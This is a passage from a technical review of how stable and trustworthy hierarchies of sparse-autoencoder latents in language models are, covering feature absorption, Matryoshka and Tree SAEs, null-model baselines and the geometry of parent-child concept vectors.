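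The third SAE recovered 75% of these tokens at the larger width and 72% at the smaller. Groups from unrelated contrasts recovered less than 2%, so chance explains almost none of this. Taking the nearest neighbours of each token's vector recovered 43–49%, and assigning each token to a single cluster recovered 21% at the smaller width. Much of the shared core can therefore be found from the vectors without an SAE, but the SAEs agree on more tokens than these simpler methods recover.

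The 72–75% applies only to tokens that two SAEs had already agreed on. The full groups had a mean Jaccard index of 0.21 at the larger width and 0.24 at the smaller. Two groups of equal size with that overlap would share 35–39% of their tokens. Part of each group therefore recurs across SAEs, but a large remainder depends on the seed.

Even so, the groups did better than a comparison of decoder vectors would suggest. Their latents had average cosine similarities of only 0.31–0.34 with their closest matches at the larger width and 0.52–0.55 at the smaller, so many would have counted as lost at the usual threshold of 0.7. He and colleagues also took the top 12 tokens of individual latents and checked which latents covered them in another SAE. Up to three latents in the second SAE typically covered 83–90% of these tokens, compared with 25% for random groups of tokens. This suggests that retraining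 often redistributes the same tokens among several latents.

These results come from one model and three seeds per width, and the SAEs learned from token vectors, not from activations on text. The groups also have no levels, so the test can't show whether branches keep their place in a tree. Changing the method mattered more than changing the seed. An SAE that the team had trained earlier, with different preprocessing, recovered only 36% of the tokens that at least two of the three newer SAEs agreed on.

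The full procedure would be easy to try on Venhoff and colleagues' 15-latent taxonomy of reasoning steps. Its latents matched across seeds with an average cosine similarity of 0.886, and they matched often enough that all three latents in a branch of three would be found in about 81% of runs.

### 814 clusters from one run

Researchers often group latents once and then build on those groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses such groups to audit preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. Developers train models to favour the response marked as better, and the audit looks for concepts that training on the data would reward by accident.

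The team trained an SAE on a version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of latents, they measured how much knowing whether one is active helps predict whether the other is. They linked the top 1% of pairs by this measure, found clusters with the Leiden algorithm (a successor to Louvain), and dropped clusters of fewer than four latents. This left 814 clusters, which they used unchanged in the rest of this analysis.

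The team checked the stability of the effects, such as responses about a certain topic being preferred more often, by splitting the preference data in half and keeping only the effects that had the same sign in both halves. But both halves used the same 814 clusters, so this did not test whether the grouping is stable.

There is good evidence that the clusters are useful. Changes predicted from the data using the clusters closely matched the changes in the model after training ($R^2 = 0.9$). The audit also found that the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored lower on a safety test. Those findings hold even if another seed would have produced different clusters. An audit that found no problems would be harder to trust, because a harmful pattern might be visible only with a cluster that this run did not produce.

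Part of the missing check could be done without retraining the SAE. The Leiden algorithm makes random choices, so it can return different groups from the same SAE. *Package ‘ClustAssess’* (Shahsavari, Munteanu and Mohorianu, 2022) describes software that reruns Leiden with many seeds and scores how consistently each item is grouped. Biologists use it for single-cell data. Applied to the 814 clusters, it would show which latents change groups from run to run.

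## Does the training objective create the hierarchy?

Retraining from many seeds can't detect an artifact that the shared training objective produces in every run. The objective trains an SAE to reconstruct activations with as little activity in its own features as possible. When one feature occurs only together with another, its parent, the encoding with the least activity rearranges the two. The parent can then disappear from the dictionary or lose part of its role, even though the network hasn't changed.

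### Two features and one penalty

Suppose a network represents "punctuation" along a direction $p$ and "comma" along a direction $c$. The two are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Commas are always punctuation, so the child feature, "comma", occurs only with its parent, "punctuation". The activation is $p$ on 20% of tokens, $p+c$ on 10%, and zero on the rest.

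An SAE with two latents can rebuild all of this exactly in two ways. The separate code has decoder vectors $p$ and $c$, so a comma needs both latents at activation 1 and costs 2. The merged code has decoder vectors $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. The second latent now rebuilds a comma alone, with an activation of $\sqrt2$ because its decoder vector has length 1. The expected penalties are

$$0.2\times 1+0.1\times 2=0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times 1+0.1\times\sqrt2\approx 0.34 .$$

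The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so training favors the merged code, which has the lower penalty. The punctuation latent then stops activating on commas, which is called feature absorption. If every punctuation token belonged to a specific kind with its own merged latent, the general latent would have no tokens left to activate on and would disappear, which is called feature splitting.

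Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove that the penalty also rewards partial mergers. If a share $\alpha$ of the parent's activation moves into the child's latent, the cost of a comma is

$$(1-\alpha)+\sqrt{1+\alpha^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\alpha=0$ to 1.62 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha=1$. Top-K SAEs have a similar incentive, but it works in a single jump. The number of active latents drops from two to one only when the merger is complete, and this frees a slot for some other feature.

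The two codes describe the same activations but give opposite evidence about the tree. In the separate code, the activation coverage of "comma" by "punctuation" is 1 and the cosine between their decoder vectors is 0. In the merged code, the coverage is 0 and the cosine is 0.71. A search for parents by coverage would find the link only in the separate code, while clustering the decoder vectors would find it only in the merged code. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the merged latent would even count as a match for the parent.

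This can happen even when the features are not nested. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) considers two yes-or-no features that can occur alone or together, and shows that adding a third latent for the combination always lowers the number of active latents. An SAE with spare latents can therefore learn "red", "triangle" and "red triangle". If the directions for the first two are perpendicular, the third has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, and a dendrogram has to merge it with one of them first. The resulting branch suggests that triangles are a kind of red thing, or the reverse. The paper proposes minimizing the description length of the code instead, which favours the extra latent only in some cases.

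So when a wider dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones, the split is evidence that the narrow latents' inputs share a direction, but not that the network has a general unit with specific ones beneath it. The loss of the broad latent also does not show that the network lacks the general feature, since in the example the activation contains $p$ on every comma.

### Which hierarchies can an optimal dictionary contain?

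*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this argument to whole dictionaries by deriving conditions that any dictionary must meet at a local optimum of the penalized loss, whatever the data. Suppose two latents are at an angle $\theta$, and the second latent's activation is centred and scaled so that its lowest value is −1. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of that activation over the inputs on which the first latent is off.

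If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, then "labrador" is always at its lowest value where "dog" is off, and the range shrinks to the single point −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta=1$, so both latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a child that is active only with its parent. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" are allowed if their directions are perpendicular. Splitting and absorption both turn a nested pair into exclusive categories, and after absorption the broad latent means "a dog of some other breed".

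Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents from an SAE on GPT-2 and found no violations of the condition on its training text. This is weaker support than it seems because the condition concerns ranges, not frequencies. Almost perfectly nested pairs can pass, since a few strongly active "labrador" tokens without "dog" would satisfy the condition.

Violations appeared on text unlike the training data. On computer code, a latent for stray spaces was active on every indentation, so it covered all the inputs of a second latent that was active inside nested indentations. A coverage tree built from code would therefore have placed the second latent under the first, even though the second responds to islands and beaches on ordinary web text.

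The training objective also sets no natural limit on splitting. Whenever an input activates two latents, a new latent pointing in that input's direction would reconstruct it at a lower sparsity penalty. With unlimited width, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent. The number of latents the researcher chooses therefore determines where a tree built from splitting ends.

Peng and colleagues predict instead that wide enough SAEs will contain both parents and children. The main difference between the theories is that Dorrell's loss penalizes all activity, whereas Peng and colleagues allow as many active latents as there are features present, so a wide dictionary gains little from merging.

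Their evidence includes a latent for words starting with "a", from a 512-latent SAE on Gemini embeddings. It was active on 96% of words starting with "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". At 2,048 latents, its counterpart was active on only 24%, 34% and 39%, because three new latents were active on those prefixes instead. At larger widths, the general latent's activity on these words rose again. However, the two widest SAEs could use 128 latents per input, while the narrowest could use only 32. When the team raised the narrow SAEs' limit to 128, the dip disappeared, so the lower limit seems to have caused this split. Anyone comparing dictionaries of different widths without checking sparsity can easily confuse the effects of width and sparsity.

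The work also exposes a problem for trees of decoder vectors. When a child occurs only with its parent, their contributions satisfy

$$z_p\,p+z_c\,c=(z_p+\lambda z_c)\,p+z_c\,(c-\lambda p)$$

for any $\lambda\ge 0$, where $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the activations. Each choice of $\lambda$ gives latents that are active on exactly the same inputs, but the angle between the two directions can be anything from 90° to nearly 180°. SAEs that agree completely on when each latent is active can thus yield different dendrograms.

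Peng and colleagues used co-activation to extract 114,762 parent-child pairs from a single dictionary, their widest Gemini SAE, including pairs that link music to jazz and jazz to John Coltrane. The match rates given earlier suggest that many of these pairs would not appear in an SAE trained with another seed.

### Trained SAEs may not reach the optimum

A theory of optimal dictionaries describes real SAEs only if training gets close to the optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with artificial activations built from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. The features formed 128 parent-child pairs, and the share of pairs in which the child occurred only with its parent varied from none to all. For a single nested pair, the global optimum is known to be the merged code from the worked example.

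None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment contained a merged latent, and none recovered all the features. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common optimizer gave the same result. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the typical feature's best-matching latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.47–0.73, and 10 to 28 times too many latents were active. Training for twice as long in one setting made almost no difference.

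This was a hard case, with about eight features active at once in only 64 dimensions, and the criteria were strict. In easier simulations, described below, standard SAEs do absorb parent features. The result still shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that latents correspond to features. If they don't, there is no true hierarchy for a tree of latents to match.

### A predicted threshold for collapse

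Children can also disappear into their parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this parent absorption, although it is the reverse of the absorption described so far, and calculate when it is the cheaper code. In their model, a family has a parent direction $v$ and children $v+\alpha r_i$. The unit vectors $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. With $k$ children present, the activation is

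$$x = k v+\alpha\sum_{i} r_i .$$

One latent per child rebuilds this exactly with $k$ active latents. A single parent latent leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2k$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the parent alone is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda\;\ge\;\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.50 with two children present and 0.33 with four. Families collapse more easily when their members are alike or tend to occur together.

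In simulations, the switch came within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings. The simulations computed the losses of the same two codes, so they mostly confirm the algebra. Trained Top-K SAEs are a better test, and they switched within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings.

The team then turned to families of nouns from WordNet and public SAEs on Pythia 160M. For each family they estimated the threshold from the model's activations. They also measured how much more closely the SAE's decoder vectors matched the parent's direction than the children's. A family with a high threshold should resist collapse and have a smaller gap, so the correlation should be negative. After controlling for family size, it was:

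| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 used to develop the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| Unseen (75 in layer 6, 41 in layer 11) | −0.605 | −0.914 |

As a control, the team replaced each family's children with random children from other families and repeated the analysis 500 times on the unseen set. None of these random groupings gave a correlation as strong as the real one ($p=0.002$, the lowest value possible with 500 draws). Most work on feature hierarchies has not tested both on unseen families and against randomized siblings.

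This measure warrants some caution, though, because it replaced a preregistered one that failed. The preregistered measure used the most active latent for each word and gave a correlation of +0.41, when the prediction required −0.6 or lower. The team traced the failure to family size. The replacement defines the family's direction differently in each layer. With layer 6's definition, the result in layer 11 is not significantly different from the result with randomized siblings ($p=0.108$). The team froze the analysis before scoring the unseen families, which guards against overfitting to the first 50, but all the evidence comes from one model. The threshold and the gap both depend on the model's activations for the same words, so part of the correlation could reflect the geometry of the families rather than a choice made in training the SAE. Repeating the test with an untrained dictionary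 would help separate these explanations.

The experiments give stronger evidence that features form families than that those families have levels. Adding a parent's direction to the model's activations raised the parent category's score by a median of 0.0523. Adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount, while random directions had almost no effect. The model's output therefore depends on something the whole family shares, but the test cannot show which member sits above the others.

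### Matryoshka SAEs

If the standard objective destroys parents, one response is to change it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trains several dictionaries nested inside one another like Russian dolls. An SAE on Gemma 2 2B, for example, had 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 each had to rebuild the activation on their own. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

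$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\big\|x-\hat x_{1:m}\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat x_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal M$ is the list of sizes.

The worked example shows why this protects parents. If the inner dictionary contains only the punctuation latent, the inner reconstruction of a comma has a squared error of 2 when that latent is inactive, because it misses all of $p+c$, and 1 when it is active. Absorption therefore adds 0.1 to the expected inner error and reduces the penalty by only about $0.06\lambda$. With both levels weighted equally, absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 1.7, whereas in a standard SAE any positive $\lambda$ is enough.

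On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate for latents that detect a word's first letter was 0.05 in a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 in a standard SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70%, against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE's latent for female words kept responding to "Lily", while in a standard SAE a separate latent responded to that name instead.

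The new objective has its own bias. *Feature Hedging* (2025) points out that the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, which mix correlated features. In the worked example, the single direction that minimizes the inner reconstruction error leans 22.5° from $p$ towards $c$, because commas are a third of all punctuation and the inner dictionary has no other way to represent them. This mixing, called hedging, adds the child to the parent latent, whereas absorption subtracts it, so the paper suggests weighting the levels to balance the two errors. The right balance depends on how often the features occur together, which nobody knows in advance for a language model.

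Even when the true tree is known, the recovered tree depends on the training objective. In the Matryoshka paper's simulation, the nested SAE recovered both parents and children, while the standard SAE absorbed the parents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested Matryoshka SAEs on another artificial tree and found that they reduced absorption in only some runs and introduced negative correlations between siblings. That paper's own design, the matching-pursuit SAE, recovered the tree perfectly. It picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. On GPT-2, however, Cao and colleagues found that it did significantly worse than a plain Top-K SAE on both absorption and splitting. Success on a simulated tree is evidently a poor predictor of how well a design will work on a real network.

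### When the architecture guarantees a tree

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE goes further by storing the links between parent and child latents, with a gate that keeps a child off whenever its parent is off. Like a Matryoshka SAE, it must also reconstruct the activation at every level, using the latents down to that level.

The gate guarantees that activation coverage is 1 for every link in such a tree, on any text and in any network. Neither high coverage nor the existence of the tree is therefore evidence about the network. The number of children can also mislead, because the training procedure periodically reassigns inactive latents to parents with a large accumulated reconstruction error per child. A parent may end up with many children because it is active often or its inputs are hard to reconstruct, rather than because the concept has many subtypes.

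Evidence that the hierarchy is not an artifact has to come from properties that the design doesn't enforce. One is whether a parent's children divide its inputs sensibly. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they cover different cases. A stronger test would be to retrain the SAE and check whether the same children end up under the same parents. Another would be to compare the learned links with random ones under the same gate, to measure how much the learned links improve the reconstruction.

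Cao and colleagues built Tree SAE because of the two failures of coverage described earlier. The latent active on 20% of tokens points along the main axis of variation in the activations. If it were independent of its supposed children, its coverage of them would be about 0.2, so its perfect coverage isn't due to chance, but it is unrelated to the children's meaning. Raising the threshold $\tau$ would not remove such links, or the link between the "time" latent and its child about political parties, because they all have perfect coverage.

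They therefore add a reconstruction condition. For each candidate child, they train a linear classifier to recognize the tokens on which the child is active, and treat the classifier's weight vector $d^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. With $d_p$ and $d_c$ as the decoder vectors of parent and child, the score of the pair is

$$S=\min\big(d^*\!\cdot d_c,\; d^*\!\cdot d_p\big).$$

Both latents must help rebuild the child's concept. The political child scores much lower than the time latent's genuine children. The 20% latent also fails, ranking only in the top 20,000 of 24,576 latents by similarity to its children's concepts.

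The new condition isn't sufficient on its own. For a latent that detects "Monday", a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" scores higher than the time latent, which is the real parent. Coverage is needed to rule out the prefix latent.

The condition can also reject a true parent. In the worked example, the classifier that separates commas from all other tokens by the widest margin uses only $c$, which is perpendicular to $p$, so the correct pair scores zero. Real activations are noisier, and a classifier trained on them will usually include some of the parent's direction. But Park and colleagues proposed that parent and child directions are perpendicular in language models, so the condition could be hardest to meet where the hierarchy fits that geometry most closely.

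Cao and colleagues compared designs by sampling 100 parents per SAE and counting a pair as correct if both decoder vectors were among the five closest to the classifier's direction. They plot the error rates without stating the values. Tree SAEs had substantially more correct pairs than Top-K, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs. The built-in links were slightly more accurate than links found by coverage in the same SAE, though some still failed. The comparison favours Tree SAE to some extent, because its loss pushes parents and children towards the condition that the test measures.

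### Keeping the branches that survive

These results suggest training SAEs on the same activations with different objectives, widths and sparsity levels, and keeping only the branches that appear in every run. Varying the seed alone cannot show whether a branch depends on these choices. The objectives should have opposing biases, because an L1 penalty and Top-K both encourage merging, so their results would agree for that reason alone.

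C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, may favor the separate code instead. It penalizes pairs of similar latents by taking the square root of each latent's summed squared activations over a whole batch and adding the two. On 100 tokens from the worked example, this sum is $\sqrt{30}+\sqrt{10}\approx 8.6$ for the separate code and $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{20}\approx 8.9$ for the merged one, the reverse of their order under the L1 penalty. The method also weights each pair by the squared cosine between its decoder vectors, so the perpendicular latents of the separate code incur no penalty.

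A fair comparison needs a definition of "the same branch" that doesn't depend on how the objective encodes the parent. Coverage and cosine both depend on this, as the two codes showed. A better definition is the set of inputs on which the parent or any of its descendants is active. In the example, this set is the same 30% of tokens under either code. Links that an architecture guarantees should not count as evidence for a branch, but the latents of a Tree SAE can still be included if the researcher ignores the built-in links and derives the branches from the latents' activity.

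The test requires 180 SAEs, one for each combination of three objectives, four widths, three sparsity levels and five seeds. Cao and colleagues trained a Tree SAE with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 in under three GPU-hours, so 180 SAEs averaging that size would take roughly 540 GPU-hours. Researchers should report the support for each branch separately by objective, width and sparsity, since an average over the grid wouldn't show that a branch always appears under one objective and never under the others.

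## Would the same hierarchy appear without a trained network?

A branch that appears across seeds, widths and objectives can still come from something all those SAEs share, such as the text or the network's architecture. To check, researchers can repeat the whole analysis on a null model, which may be a network or a dataset, and see how much of the tree still appears.

### What a null keeps and what it destroys

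A good null keeps everything that could produce the tree by some other route and destroys only the structure under test. If it destroys more than that, real data will beat it too easily, which is why M3C's reference tables keep the correlations between genes. If it keeps the structure itself, nothing can beat it. Four nulls suit a tree of latents, and each tests a different claim:

| Null | Keeps | Destroys | What it means if the tree appears anyway |
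|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations | how often each latent is active | which latents are active together | activation frequencies explain the tree |
| Random dictionary | the trained network and the text | the directions or activation patterns the SAE learned | the tree doesn't depend on what the SAE learned |
| Untrained network | the text, the architecture and the SAE method | everything the network learned | training the network isn't needed |
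| Word-count embedding | how often words occur near each other | the network | simple statistics of the text are enough |

The easiest of these to run is to shuffle each latent's activations across tokens, separately for every latent. If the text has 100,000 tokens, the earlier "punctuation" latent, active on 10,000 of them, would cover about 10% of the "comma" latent's tokens after shuffling, so its real coverage of 0.95 is far above chance. A latent active on 95% of all tokens would reach 0.95 even after shuffling, which would show that its coverage is no better than chance. But shuffling would not rule out the meaningless latent that Cao and colleagues found, because its perfect coverage of its supposed children is also far above chance.

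Shuffling also changes how many latents are active on each token, which a Top-K SAE fixes at $k$. A stricter version swaps activations between two latents at a time. If latent A is active on token 1 but not token 2, and latent B is active on token 2 but not token 1, the swap makes A active on token 2 and B active on token 1. Many such swaps randomize which latents are active on which tokens, but keep the number of active latents per token and the number of active tokens per latent the same.

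### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained Top-K SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies. In one copy, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) and randomized the other weight matrices the same way. They also used the Pythia models as they were before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

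For 100 latents per SAE, a language model described each latent using the texts that activated it most. The language model was then given examples with some tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, the randomized networks scored relatively low, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer model.

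One possible reason is that random weights preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions plus noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, so an SAE can still find it. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks make their input sparser. Their toy experiments gave some support to both explanations.

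The equation implies that an SAE that recovers $z$ will find the same parents and children before and after an untrained linear layer, because activation coverage depends only on which entries of $z$ are active together. Random matrices also roughly preserve angles in high dimensions, so a dendrogram of decoder vectors should mostly survive too. A tree found in a middle layer could therefore be a tree of the token embeddings that the layers in between only passed along. Real layers are not linear, so we can't predict the result of the comparison from this argument, but it is a reason to run it.

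Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. They took the texts on which each latent was most active and computed the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which is low if the latent responds to one token and high if it responds to many. The entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the randomized ones, whose latents mostly responded to one token or a few. Since a latent for a broad category has to respond to many different tokens, this suggests that the upper levels of a tree would be sparse in an untrained network. But Heap and colleagues did not cluster the latents or look for parent-child relationships between them, so this remains untested.

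The choice of untrained network also matters. The models before training differed more from the trained ones than the re-randomized copies did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights and the copies keep the trained size. For a tree, the more important choice is whether to keep the trained embeddings. If "north" and "south" enter a randomized network with their trained vectors, they are already similar, which is enough to explain a branch for compass directions. Running the analysis with and without the trained embeddings would show how much of the tree was already present in them.

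### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized the dictionary instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a latent is active stay random, apart from its threshold.
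- In the soft-frozen decoder, the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

Such baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs. Their latents scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. In sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a review, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. Causal editing tries, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about the language spoken there. The baselines did slightly better on this task, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

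These figures don't all come from the same baseline, though. For SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds, the scores were:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

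One baseline nearly matches the trained SAEs on probing but is well behind on editing, while another matches them on editing but is behind on probing. In 30 comparisons per measure, covering two architectures, three layers and five kinds of frozen dictionary, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Their lead was often smaller than one would expect if the scores depended on having found the network's real features.

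The soft-frozen decoder is also not very random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a component of about 0.02 along any given direction, so the constraint allows a component nearly thirty times larger than chance. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner null, and it does considerably worse on reconstruction and editing.

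A test of a tree has to randomize the part of the network from which the tree is built. A dendrogram of decoder vectors should be compared with one from a frozen random decoder, and a tree based on co-activation with one from a frozen random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their random decoder vectors from a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. This method resembles M3C's and gives a stricter null for a dendrogram than drawing directions evenly from the whole space, because the vectors concentrate along the same main axes as the activations.

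The match rates between seeds already show that trained decoder vectors are not merely random. A frozen decoder with a new seed would have new directions, and almost none of them would match the old ones. So the latents that appear in nearly every run must come from something in the activations.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, and Top-K recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, Top-K found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. Top-K's advantage did not carry over to the real language model, where frozen versions of it were again competitive.

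With unequal frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. If the same happens in language models, trees will lack many of their leaves, because a child that occurs only with its parent cannot be more common than the parent. The simulation could not show this directly, because its features were active independently of one another and so had no parents or children. A further test on simulated data with correlated features again found Top-K ahead, but it scored individual features, not the relations between them. So neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Heap and colleagues have tested whether a hierarchy of latents beats a null.

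The closest positive result concerns groups of SAE features. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that these groups lie together in space far more than they would if the geometry were random. But random geometry is a weak null model, because it removes the influence of the text along with everything else.

### Right angles between parents and children

The dispute over the right angles that Park and colleagues found between parent and child concepts shows how much depends on the null. A language model scores each possible next token $y$ by taking the dot product of its final activation with an output vector $\gamma(y)$. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues first whiten these vectors,

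$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big),$$

which makes them vary equally in every direction. They then define a vector for a concept by its effect. Adding the "animal" vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, since otherwise adding the vector would favour some animals over others. With a suitable choice of length for each vector, they proved that

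$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0 .$$

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a step at right angles to it. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. In Gemma 2B, the cosines between parent concepts' vectors and the steps to their child concepts were close to zero, as predicted.

Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, objected that categories of unrelated words gave the same picture. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the longer version of the objection, explains why with an invented example. Take six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions, where whitening can make their vectors exactly perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If the token vectors have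 length 1, Park and colleagues' definition gives

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac13(\ell_a+\ell_b+\ell_c), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = \ell_a .$$

Then $\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\ell_{\text{lant}} = 1/3$ and $\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\ell_{\text{blegg}} = 3/9 = 1/3$, so the difference is zero, which gives the right angle. (The post itself uses the sum of the three vectors, for which the relation fails, but the argument works with the average.) The same calculation works for any set and any subset of it. A right angle between parent and child therefore follows from the way the sets are nested, whatever the words mean. Gemma has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but most pairs can be nearly so.

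In a comment on the first post, one of the original paper's authors agreed that the experiments had lacked baselines and described new ones. The author also corrected part of the objection. Golechha and Nandi had presented joy and sadness as perpendicular although they are opposites, but their plot did not use an estimate of the vector for joy. With that estimate, the cosine between "sadness" and the step from "joy" to "sadness" was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

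One of the new baselines replaces the parent with a random concept, which gives a cosine far from zero. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the contrast is largely trivial. If $c$ is the child and $r$ is a random concept almost perpendicular to it, then $(c-r)\cdot r \approx -\|r\|^2$, which can't be zero. If the vectors have equal length, the cosine is about −0.71. This baseline would give the same result in a space with no semantic structure.

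A better baseline shuffles the output vectors among the words, which keeps the nesting of the sets but destroys their meaning. The right angles remained, as expected from the blegg example. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. With this change, the shuffled vectors gave cosines of around −0.2, while the cosines for the real vectors stayed close to zero.

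The −0.2 is roughly what random vectors should give. Suppose the token vectors are perpendicular with length 1, each concept's vector is the average of its sampled words, and the parent's sample has $m$ words. Only 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample, so the dot product of the two averages is $0.7/m$, while the parent's squared length is $1/m$. If the parent has $R$ times as many words as the child, the cosine between the parent and the step to the child is

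$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{R-0.4}},$$

or −0.21 for $R=2.5$. In the real vectors, the missing 30% make little difference because animal words share a direction, whether or not the parent's sample includes them.

This control does show that training produced some of the structure. In a separate test, Park and colleagues fitted a concept's vector on 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The unseen words landed close to the predicted value of 1, and random words landed close to 0. After shuffling, the unseen words also landed close to 0. So the categories are real in the sense that their members share a direction that carries over to new words. The right angle is weaker evidence, because in 2,048 dimensions any direction that separates mammals from other animals would be nearly perpendicular to the shared direction by default.

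Park and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding the direction from "plant" to "animal". This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds between reptiles and mammals by only 0.06. They added the direction just before the model scores the next token, where the effect is a dot product of fixed vectors and is the same for every text. The experiment therefore confirms the geometry of the output vectors but doesn't test whether earlier layers use the hierarchy.

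### A tree from word counts

Nava and Wyart approached the same geometry from the other end and asked what word counts alone would produce. Their proof that broad branches separate before fine ones has five steps:

1. For each pair of words, compare how often they occur near each other, $P_{ij}$, with how often they would by chance, $P_iP_j$:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

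   A pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance gets a value of 1.

2. Earlier work showed that word2vec's vectors can be written in terms of the eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors are the main axes along which the word vectors differ.

3. Assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance $d$ between the two words in the taxonomy, is always positive, and gets smaller as $d$ grows. In WordNet the average of $M_{ij}$ behaves this way, though individual pairs scatter around it.

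4. In a perfectly balanced tree with two branches at every split, swapping the two branches leaves all distances unchanged, and so leaves the matrix unchanged. Because of this symmetry, every eigenvector can be chosen to be one of two kinds. Either it has the same value for all words at the same depth, or it has opposite values on the two sides of one split and zero everywhere else.

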